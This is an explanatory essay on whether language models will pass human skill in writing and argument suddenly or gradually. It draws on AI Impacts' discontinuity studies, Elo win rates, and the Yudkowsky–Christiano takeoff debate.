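# Will language models pass human ability in writing and argument suddenly or gradually?

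## What would count as a jump past human ability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, one small piece at a time, after training on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The models have trained on more text than any person could read, and they write faster than any person can. People who study them disagree about how they will surpass skilled people in writing and argument. Some forecasters expect a sudden change, in which a model far better than any essayist or debater appears soon after one that is visibly worse than a good one. Others expect models to improve through the range of human skill in small steps, as most technologies have improved. A third group doubts that there is a single human level to pass, because a model can be better than people at one part of a task and worse at another.

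Much of the disagreement turns on what "suddenly" means and on what one measures. Both need some background on how these models work.

### How a language model works

A token is a small piece of text, either a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, developers run the model over existing text and adjust its parameters, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts these tokens. It is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Scale usually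 means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computation, taken together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, a pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A freshly pretrained model continues text well but answers questions poorly. Developers fix this in post-training by showing the model examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human raters who say which answer they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. Essays and speeches have no such check, so their reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

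Since late 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation each time someone uses the model. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube". A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chose the coffee bean. Through 2025, according to the report, gains came increasingly from post-training and this extra computation, and less from size alone. This matters for forecasts because a change of method can alter the pace of progress even while models grow at a steady rate.

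The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, including its own output so far. Retrieval is the use of software to find passages in an outside collection, such as the web or a library of documents, and place them in that window. Without retrieval, a model can use only the text in the window and what it learned in training.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are convenient, but their questions may have appeared in a model's training data. Good scores also often fail to carry over to ordinary work, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". Because any one benchmark soon becomes too easy, the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

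### Measuring a jump in years

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the most careful definition of a jump. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

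AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* turns this into arithmetic:

size = (new value − old value) ÷ (previous yearly rate) − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year until then, and is now 800. The gain of 200 is worth a hundred years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes exactly a century's expected progress all at once has no discontinuity.

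One real example comes from computer chess, where a Swedish association played programs against one another for decades and published their ratings. The top rating rose from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later, a gain of 303 points. It had risen by about 57 points a year since 1984, so the gain equaled 5.3 years of progress at that rate, or "a bit over five years" in AI Impacts' first account, which dated the jump to 2007. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* later dated it to 2008 and called it a four-year discontinuity, which is the same figure minus the year that had passed. Even four years overstates the improvement in software, because the association moved some programs to faster computers at the same time, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Without those 120 points, the top program was about two years ahead of the trend.

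AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred, so the chess case is too small to be either. It also labels a discontinuity "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, because it is not surprising when a point misses a line drawn through sparse or noisy data.

These thresholds suit ships and bridges better than language models. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ten years of progress at that rate would be 140 points, but the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36. A single release worth even three years of progress would be extraordinary in this field, so requiring ten more or less rules out a jump in advance.

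AI Impacts treats measures that start from zero separately. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. That is infinitely many years of progress by the formula, but it is of no interest. The first machine-written novel to win a major prize would be a similar case. AI Impacts argues that if such a first is important, some broader measure with past data should also change. For the novel, that measure might be the scores readers give to machine-written fiction in general.

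### Steps, trend breaks and fast smooth growth

The chess jump happened only once. After 2008 the top rating barely moved for five years, and by 2013 it was 3241, slightly below the old trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from the jump would have greatly overestimated later ratings.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found one in the production of books in Western Europe, where the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. A step and a break can also happen together. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. A break takes longer to establish than a step, which is visible the day it happens. AI Impacts generally waits for a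 third data point before it treats the faster rate as the new trend.

Progress can also be very fast without a step or a break if it follows a curve that keeps steepening. Whether such progress counts as a jump depends on the curve one fits to the data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years' progress when compared with a straight line or an exponential, but none when compared with a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential.

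Language models recently seem to have jumped in ability and begun improving faster at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit was two separate straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher than the older kind and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The three that did are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Writing and argument can't be checked this way, and Epoch AI warns that progress on such tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

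### Three curves that can jump

People who say that AI "jumped" may have any of three graphs in mind.

Ability can jump as models get larger without jumping over time. A skill might be absent in a small model and present in one ten times larger, but change could still be slow if developers build and release the sizes in between one after another. Ability might also rise smoothly with scale but suddenly over time, if one developer multiplies its computing budget in a single year.

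Another graph plots the frontier, the best result any model has reached, against time. This is the graph AI Impacts' definition applies to, and the one that matters most to the forecasters' dispute.

The last plots what the public sees at each release, which can be much rougher than the frontier. ChatGPT astonished people in late 2022, but an earlier version, InstructGPT, had come out that January, as Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out. Later the public's view became smoother. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) records that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top since February 2024 at about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the gain over seven weeks is about two points, which few users would notice, but someone who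 tries the best model once a year sees a 14-point jump. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly observed in *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* that progress had felt slow because releases were so frequent and each step so small.

Companies also use models internally that outsiders never get to test. If a company held back several generations and then released the latest, the public would see a sudden jump in ability that the company's own staff had seen happen gradually.

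### The human range, and what a win rate means

The human range on a task runs from a beginner's performance to the best person's. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets this range at ratings from about 800 to 2882, the highest anyone has held. Chess programs took decades to cross it.

People disagree about whether the range of human ability is wide or narrow in general. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side on a scale that also includes mice and minds far beyond ours. In his view, human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible brains, so a machine might cross the gap between them quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects cases in which people differ enormously. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university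 students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. But the piece also notes that such differences reveal little about how hard intelligence is to engineer, because harmful mutations would produce large differences between people either way, just as runners with nearly identical bodies finish far apart. It adds that there is no good single scale of cognitive performance. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* works around this by dividing people into average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers, and placing each group on Epoch AI's index. This is workable for technical and scientific questions, though even there the data on human scores is thin.

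For writing and argument, researchers mostly compare two texts or two speakers and ask judges which is better. The result is a win rate, and the Elo system turns win rates into distances. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

and, turned round, *D* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). For a win rate of 54 percent, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 0.54 ÷ 0.46, or 1.174. The logarithm of that is 0.070, and the distance is 28 points. For 62 percent the distance is 85.

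| Win rate | Elo difference |
|---|---|
| 54% | 28 |
| 62% | 85 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 91% | about 400 |
| 99% | about 800 |

A headline saying that readers prefer a model's stories to those of human authors could rest on any row of this table. In chess the top row and the bottom ones were many years apart. The program that first out-rated every human, in 2006, had 2902 points, which gives it an expected score of 53 percent against the best human rating on record. The best program of July 2020 had 3558, for an expected 98 percent. (Ratings from human and machine lists are only roughly comparable.)

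Differences in taste complicate converting win rates to points. A chess game has a result, but two readers of the same pair of stories may prefer different ones. Suppose readers choose more or less at random in six comparisons out of ten and recognise the better text in the other four. Even a far superior writer would then win only 70 percent of the time, which is a lead of 147 points by the formula. A win rate in writing should therefore be compared with another from the same judges, and the natural choice is how often they prefer the most admired human authors to competent professionals.

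### The question for writing and for argument

To test writing, a model and human authors of known standing should be given the same brief and length, and readers should compare the results without knowing which is which. To test argument, the model should debate experienced debaters, with success measured by either the judges' verdicts or the change in listeners' opinions. These two measures can give different results, since a speaker may win the judges' verdict without changing listeners' opinions.

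A model has passed human ability on a writing or argument task when it wins more than half its contests against the best people. It is far above human ability when it beats the best people by a wider margin than they beat competent professionals, with the same judges. A jump past human ability is a single advance that takes the best models from below skilled people to far above the best people, where the same progress would have taken many years at the previous rate.

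If the best models had been gaining 50 Elo points a year against a fixed panel of debaters and were winning 30 percent of debates, and the next model to take the lead won 90 percent, that would count as a jump. The new model would have gained 529 points, more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate, and the sceptics of sudden change would have been wrong. In writing, a jump would be a long run of slowly improving models whose novels readers ranked below those of ordinary professionals, followed by a model whose novels the same readers ranked clearly above those of the best living authors, with no model of intermediate ability even in the laboratories.

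A rise in a model's win rate from 48 to 54 percent against the same debaters would not qualify. Newspapers would report that models had gone from worse than humans to better, but the gain is 42 rating points, less than a year's progress at the assumed rate. A launch that amazed the public would not qualify either if lesser-known or unreleased models had already reached the levels in between. A trend break is the hardest case to classify by eye. If the yearly gain rose from 50 points to 150 and stayed there, models would go from winning 30 percent of debates to 90 percent in about three and a half years. That would be fast by historical standards and leave debaters little time to adjust, but each release would beat the panel only a little more often than the last.

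## The case for a sudden jump

People who expect a jump usually start by pointing out that language models already read more widely and write faster than any human writer. If a model's essays are still worse than a good essayist's, it must lack something else. Once developers supply that, the argument goes, the model's advantages in reading and speed will take effect all at once, and models will spend little time at the level of a merely good writer.

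### Uneven skills

AI Impacts describes an argument for a sudden jump based on uneven skills. A machine that replaces a person at some task needs a minimum level of every ability the task requires. Abilities improve at different rates, so when the last one reaches its minimum, the others may be far beyond theirs. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to be safe in all circumstances before anyone lets it drive alone. By then it may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could jump when such cars become common, even though the cars had been improving at this for years.

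AI Impacts (2014) argued that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be much better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look "very super-human".

Machines could have enormous advantages over brains, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. Software is also easy to copy and edit. Bostrom expects machines to have much better working memory too, since people can hold only four or five items in mind. *Superintelligence 5* is less sure, because a person with a sheet of paper already has something like a larger working memory.

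In writing, the missing ability might be judgement, the ability to tell a good idea, sentence or argument from a poor one. It might also be the ability to keep a plot or line of reasoning consistent over a whole book. Either could be a threshold ability, without which the others are of little use.

AI Impacts doubts that uneven skills produce many jumps. If they did, jumps should occur whenever one technology replaces another, but large jumps are rare even though such replacements are common. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, covers 38 histories of technological progress, a sample that favoured cases where someone suspected a jump. Even so, only about 1.4 percent of new data points were clearly more than a century ahead of the trend.

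A low average still leaves room for exceptions. Few new technologies have beaten their predecessors ten-million-fold on any measure, but AI Impacts accepts that there may be special reasons to expect such a jump in AI. It also acknowledges that it may have missed similar jumps elsewhere, because they resemble the uninteresting case of a new product going from zero units to one.

AI Impacts also objects that new tools usually help people before they replace them. Drivers used computers to navigate long before cars could drive themselves, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. Writers have likewise used search engines for decades and now use language models for research. In a fair contest, the human opponent can already look up much of what the machine has memorized, which reduces the sudden advantage of a machine that can do all the writing itself.

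This works less well for speed. AI Impacts itself points out that if computers were fast but could not drive safely, a human driver could not use their speed. Editing has the same problem. Someone who asks a model for a hundred openings to an essay still has to read them at human speed, and the extra drafts are wasted until the model can choose among them itself. So if models lack judgement, their speed is the advantage that people have been least able to use.

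### The first flight across the Atlantic

Aviation is the clearest historical example of a threshold ability. Until the end of the First World War, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The unofficial speed record for passenger liners in regular service, the Blue Riband, had risen in small steps for about eighty years. It rose from 18.6 knots in 1884 to about 26 knots in 1909, or roughly 0.3 knots a year.

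The Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of 30 miles per hour. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes gained range and speed over the next sixteen years, but the extra speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none could cross without stopping.

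In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times the record speed for passenger liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had taken sixteen years to become about four times as fast, but the Atlantic record rose by that factor in a single flight.

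Speeds also rose faster afterwards. The record reached 174 knots in 1938, 288 in 1945 and 1,035 with Concorde in 1973. This fits a pattern that Grace noticed across the 38 histories. The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of them, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If language models jump past skilled writers, this pattern would suggest faster progress after the jump, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking.

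The intercontinental missile is a similar case. Before 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. Early missiles flew at about 11,000 miles per hour and cut the minimum time between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so any missile with enough range would break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that an observer who had followed rocket speeds and aeroplane speeds separately could have predicted the jump.

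These records jumped because of the range requirement. Without such a barrier, a faster-improving technology is only equal to the slower one at the moment it overtakes it, so the record starts rising faster but doesn't jump. Bostrom describes something like this for AI. According to the readers' summary in *Superintelligence 6*, another discussion from the same group, a system may perform as well as the better of two components, so its progress can suddenly switch from one component's pace to the other's. That would be a trend break. For a jump, the better component must already be well ahead while something prevents anyone from using it.

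A murder mystery whose solution contradicts its third chapter has failed, however good its sentences are, just as an aeroplane that can fly only 800 miles cannot cross the Atlantic non-stop. But shorter pieces of writing are useful too. A writer who can hold a piece together for 800 words can publish newspaper columns, and between the column and the long novel there are essays, short stories and novellas. If the length over which models write well grows steadily, they would pass people in one form after another. Each form might see its own jump, but readers' opinion of machine writing in general, which is the measure AI Impacts would look at, would rise more smoothly.

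### How abilities combine

Whether gaining a missing ability causes a sudden jump depends on how abilities combine. Suppose a person scores 1 on each ability and 1 overall. A hypothetical model scores 1,000 on memory, 100 on speed and 0.5 on judgement, and its judgement then rises to 1.

| How the abilities combine | Score with half of human judgement | Score with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest ability sets the score | 0.5 | 1 |
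| The score is the average of the three | 366.8 | 367 |
| The three multiply | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| The three multiply, but the score is zero below human judgement | 0 | 100,000 |

If the weakest ability sets the score, the model catches up with people and then improves only as fast as its judgement does, whatever its memory and speed. If the score is the average of the abilities, the model was already hundreds of times better than people, and better judgement hardly changes its score. Multiplying the abilities gives no jump past human ability either, since the model already scores 50,000 with poor judgement. Only the last rule takes the model from below people to far above them in one step. This requires judgement to be a threshold and the other abilities to multiply once the model has crossed it.

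A threshold need not be perfectly sharp. Suppose any one bad decision out of seventeen ruins a book. If the model's chance of getting each decision right is *J* times a person's, its chance of getting all seventeen right is *J*¹⁷ times a person's, and its score is 100,000 × *J*¹⁷. At half of human judgement the score is 0.76, slightly worse than a person's. At 0.6 it is 17, at 0.7 it is 233 and at full human judgement it is 100,000. If judgement improved by a tenth of the human level each year, the score would rise about 22-fold in the first year, or 30 percent a month. People would soon be far behind, but if a company released a model every month, none would be dramatically better than the last. This would be a jump only if judgement improved suddenly or if nobody built the models in between.

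The assumption that abilities multiply is also open to doubt. A writer can turn speed into quality by writing many drafts and keeping the best. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. But the writer has to recognise the best draft. If the writer's judgement correlates only 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain is half as large, and with no judgement it is zero. Speed and judgement therefore reinforce each other, as the jump argument requires, but the gain grows smoothly with judgement and slowly with speed. Writing ten thousand drafts instead of a hundred raises the expected best from 2.5 standard deviations to only about 3.9. So a model a hundred times faster than another with the same judgement would be a noticeably better writer, but far less than a hundred times better.

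Some real problems have sharp thresholds. *Superintelligence 5* gives the computer science example of dividing a network in two so that the number of links cut is within 15 percent of the largest possible. Making a method 10 percent faster speeds up every problem by 10 percent, but making its answers slightly more accurate may bring them within the 15 percent limit for the first time, and a task that used to take enormously long suddenly becomes quick. Essays have no official limit like this, but the people who use them may impose one. An editor with room for only one article wants the best available, so a writer who is consistently slightly better could win every commission.

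AI Impacts considers two arguments for a sudden jump. The first is that steady improvement might have a sudden payoff, as when a better boat is the first to reach the next island. The second is that, because people do most of the world's skilled work, going from slightly worse than people to slightly better might bring an especially large payoff. AI Impacts replies that people know about valuable thresholds in advance and spend money to reach them. If a gun were a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would build it even at nearly a hundred times the cost, so usefulness per dollar would barely jump. AI Impacts admits that this reply is mostly theoretical, but it offers the atomic bomb as a supporting case. The bomb was a huge leap in explosive power per unit of weight, but not obviously in explosive power per dollar.

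AI Impacts points out that human skill varies, and that a machine's advantage over people varies from task to task. A model slightly better than the weakest professional columnist is still worse than the others, so it would take over commissions gradually. If everyone wrote about equally well, a small improvement could take the model past all of them.

### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky's comparison of the village idiot with Einstein is a reason to think that people do stand close together. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* places the two near each other on a scale of intelligence, whereas the everyday scale has them at opposite ends. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so he considers the difference in design between them tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. When Yudkowsky showed his scale at a conference in 2006,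 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. He says human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and he finds it amazing that anyone managed to do physics with one. If brains evolved partly for arguing, the best human debaters may be closer to the limit of what is possible than the best physicists are.

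A narrow human range could make steady progress look sudden. If AI took fifty years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a village idiot, and the distance from the village idiot to Einstein were a hundredth as great, AI would cross the human range in six months at the same pace. By AI Impacts' definition, this would not be a discontinuity, because progress never departs from its trend. According to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Bostrom's book cites Yudkowsky's warning that AI might make an "apparently sharp jump" only because people mistake the village idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the intelligence scale.

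In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that sharp jumps in intelligence "are possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", but said he could not support this with a precise calculation.

The similar anatomy of human brains is weak evidence about how long AI will take to cross the human range. A small difference in design can still be hard for engineers to find, and building a machine as capable as the village idiot doesn't teach them how to build an Einstein. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people are close together in the way the argument requires, but says it would reconsider given evidence that people differ very little in some mental ability that matters almost everywhere. Yudkowsky has since said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. He has not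 withdrawn his claim about the range of ability above Einstein, but that claim bears more on how far models could eventually go than on how suddenly they will get there.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Human evolution is the main natural example of a small change with enormous effects. Humans diverged from the other great apes recently by evolutionary standards. Bostrom writes that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation led to "a great leap in cognitive ability", which allowed people to think abstractly, exchange complex thoughts and accumulate knowledge over generations. If evolution got so quickly from an animal that can't write to one that can write *Middlemarch*, AI researchers might do something similar. A few modest changes could turn a model that seemed hopeless at argument into an excellent one.

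AI Impacts replies that natural selection favoured animals that survived and prospered in the short run, not those that were good at mathematics or literature. By that standard, humans may not have been so far ahead of earlier hominids. A breeder who selected directly for human accomplishments could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at the same things. This reply is strong for language models because their developers do select directly for good answers and good prose. Developers also have good reason to build and sell the intermediate versions that evolution may have skipped.

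AI Impacts also questions whether human success comes mainly from individual intelligence. Language lets people pass on what they learn, so a group can know far more than any member could discover alone. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's defence that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have impressive skills, which suggests that individual intelligence explains much of human success. The post replies that such bands are not fully isolated, since they inherited a language and the discoveries of many earlier generations. If shared knowledge made most of the difference, the chimpanzee comparison gives less reason to expect a similar leap from language models, because they learn from that knowledge from the start of their training.

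One variant of the argument holds that humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees mainly because their brains are larger, so adding computing hardware to an AI system might bring disproportionate gains. AI Impacts responds that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time their systems approached human ability. A sudden gain would require a sudden opportunity to add more, such as one company multiplying its budget. Some people have also used brain size to argue that AI would move quickly from an ordinary human level to Einstein's. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, concluded that this argument "does not work in a straightforward way", though a more careful reading of the evidence might still support it.

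### The text waiting for a reader

Bostrom's remaining argument is that a machine could learn very quickly from existing text. People have written down a large part of what they know, but no person can read more than a tiny fraction of it. The first machine able to read with human understanding could go through this text at computer speed, and its knowledge would grow enormously within a short time without any further improvement in its design. In *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's readers call this a content overhang, a resource that built up before anything could use it.

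One participant objected that a machine able to read very fast would probably have learned to read by going through most of the internet, improving a little at a time. By the time it understood text as well as a person, it would have little left to read. Another participant suggested that machines with less than human intelligence perhaps can't read at all, and that the right method fails completely until it suddenly works. But the same participant admitted that this doesn't explain why the ability to read should appear so abruptly.

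Language models have developed much as the objection predicted. They were already pretraining on large parts of the web when their writing was clumsy and often nonsensical, so they used up much of the supposed overhang before they could read well.

A weaker version of Bostrom's point still holds. A model with better judgement might learn more from books that earlier models had already processed, just as a student who can't follow a proof gets little from a mathematics library but may get a great deal from it five years later. Developers can already get some of this gain whenever they train a new model on the old text, so it should come gradually unless judgement itself improves abruptly. Another reader in the discussion doubted that reading alone would be enough, since people acquire much of their skill through practice and failure, and a model that had studied every handbook on rhetoric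 might still need to practise debating and lose many times.

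## The case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that before a model gains any ability that models still lack, an earlier model will probably have a weaker form of it, and people will already be using that earlier model. The objection to the content overhang, that a machine would learn to read a little at a time, is one case of this argument.

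### Why a weaker version usually comes first

A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so someone will usually build it first. Christiano adds that the worse version is worth nearly as much, so people have reason to build it as soon as they can. His essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated passage by passage, gives an example. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A sudden jump would require every competitor to pass up those profits.

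Christiano expects life to change quickly. He forecasts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate for his blog Astral Codex Ten. That is growth of about 3 percent a year, while a four-year doubling requires 19 percent. Christiano also gives the sudden alternative about a one-in-three chance.

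Most kinds of writing fit his argument well, because somebody will pay for slightly better text at almost every level between clumsy and brilliant. A model can write passable business letters long before it can write a good essay, and the income from those letters helps pay for the next model. A model that would lose any debate can still help a debater prepare by listing the objections an opponent is likely to raise.

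Literary fiction is a harder case for gradual progress, because a novel nearly as good as a prizewinner may find almost no readers. A company that trained a model only to write novels would therefore earn little until the model matched the best novelists. But the models that write letters also write stories, and their stories can improve as a by-product of general training. A jump in fiction alone would require a skill that general training barely improves and that a company suddenly starts training seriously.

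Christiano's essay also answers the argument from threshold abilities. If one ability makes the others useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive model to get it early, so the first model to have it will be weak in other ways. Reasoning models are an example, since they give better answers but are slower and more expensive. If good writing depends on judgement, the first models with enough of it may be too slow and expensive to write a thousand drafts.

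Yudkowsky replies that such a model would still have everything else it had learned from its training data. The first humans to think abstractly could not also write computer programs or do fast, exact arithmetic. He seems right that a slow model keeps its knowledge, but a model that needs an hour for each page has lost much of its advantage in speed.

Christiano does expect jumps in some places. A single project can leap ahead when its programmers learn a trick they had missed, but the best project in the world rarely can, because its team has already used the easy tricks. A neglected field can leap ahead when a rich company takes an interest. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over its entire history to $1 trillion in one year.

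### What 38 histories of technology show

Christiano's argument is about incentives, and the AI Impacts study of past technologies gives some idea of whether incentives have worked this way. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty, to find inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Then they looked for historical data on related quantities, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the heights of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

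AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, but judged only 20 robust, meaning clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump.

12 in 38 is probably too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound. The ten events also overlap in subject, with four coming from three trends in how fast people, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic. But the researchers examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

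The right base rate depends on what one wants to forecast. Robust jumps of more than a century were 1.4 percent of new data points but made up about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend. A forecast of whether the next model will be a jump should start from 1.4 percent, while a forecast of whether a particular stretch of progress will happen in a jump, such as the stretch from below skilled writers to far above the best, should start from 14 percent. Grace reads the 14 percent in the same way, and concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. Still, gradual progress is more likely, since the share was only 14 percent even in a sample chosen for its jumps. Little can be inferred from these figures about jumps of two or three years, which would matter a great deal for language models. Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions still to investigate.

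Some of the ten events had a similar cause, a new physical phenomenon. Weight for weight, the best explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over about a thousand years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, made a smaller leap. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 a new ceramic worked at over 90.

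Thresholds explain other sudden jumps, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight. A telegraph cable is useless until it reaches the far shore, and in 1858 the first one to cross the Atlantic cut the time for a short message from over a week to less than a day. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a huge jump only for short messages.

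Sudden spending also contributed to some past jumps. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full, and it lost money for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells carried little explosive and couldn't hit a target smaller than a city.

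The ship and the gun broke records for size and height without being much good at their jobs. This turns out to be common. AI Impacts sorted its trends by whether they measured a product's main purpose or only some desirable feature:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
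| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The counts include jumps that were not robust, and six trends is a very small sample. Grace also leaves open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them. Still, the pattern fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoothest on the things people most want to improve. The amount of text a model can take in is a feature, and one design change might multiply it. Essay quality is closer to a model's main purpose, so by Christiano's argument it should improve more smoothly.

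Neither of the two AI trends in the study, computer chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump. In 2012, the image-recognition neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, although it changed many researchers' minds about neural networks.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace found none of the arguments for a jump very compelling, but wrote that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the matter disagreed. Yudkowsky, the best known of them, accepted in the 2021 exchange that every invention has forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with most of an invention's technology has a proportionate share of its effect. He argued that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions, and that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their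 first aeroplane were not just slightly slower aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny, continuous change in the material can produce opposite results. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. Yudkowsky thinks AI systems that improve themselves will behave like this, whereas Christiano expects systems that are mediocre at improving AI to come years before systems that are great at it.

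They also disagreed about chimpanzees. Christiano answered, much as AI Impacts did, that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, humans prove that a fairly small change to a brain can bring many abilities at once. AI researchers might stumble on a similar change. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it is little help in judging how likely researchers are to find such a change before building many useful systems without it.

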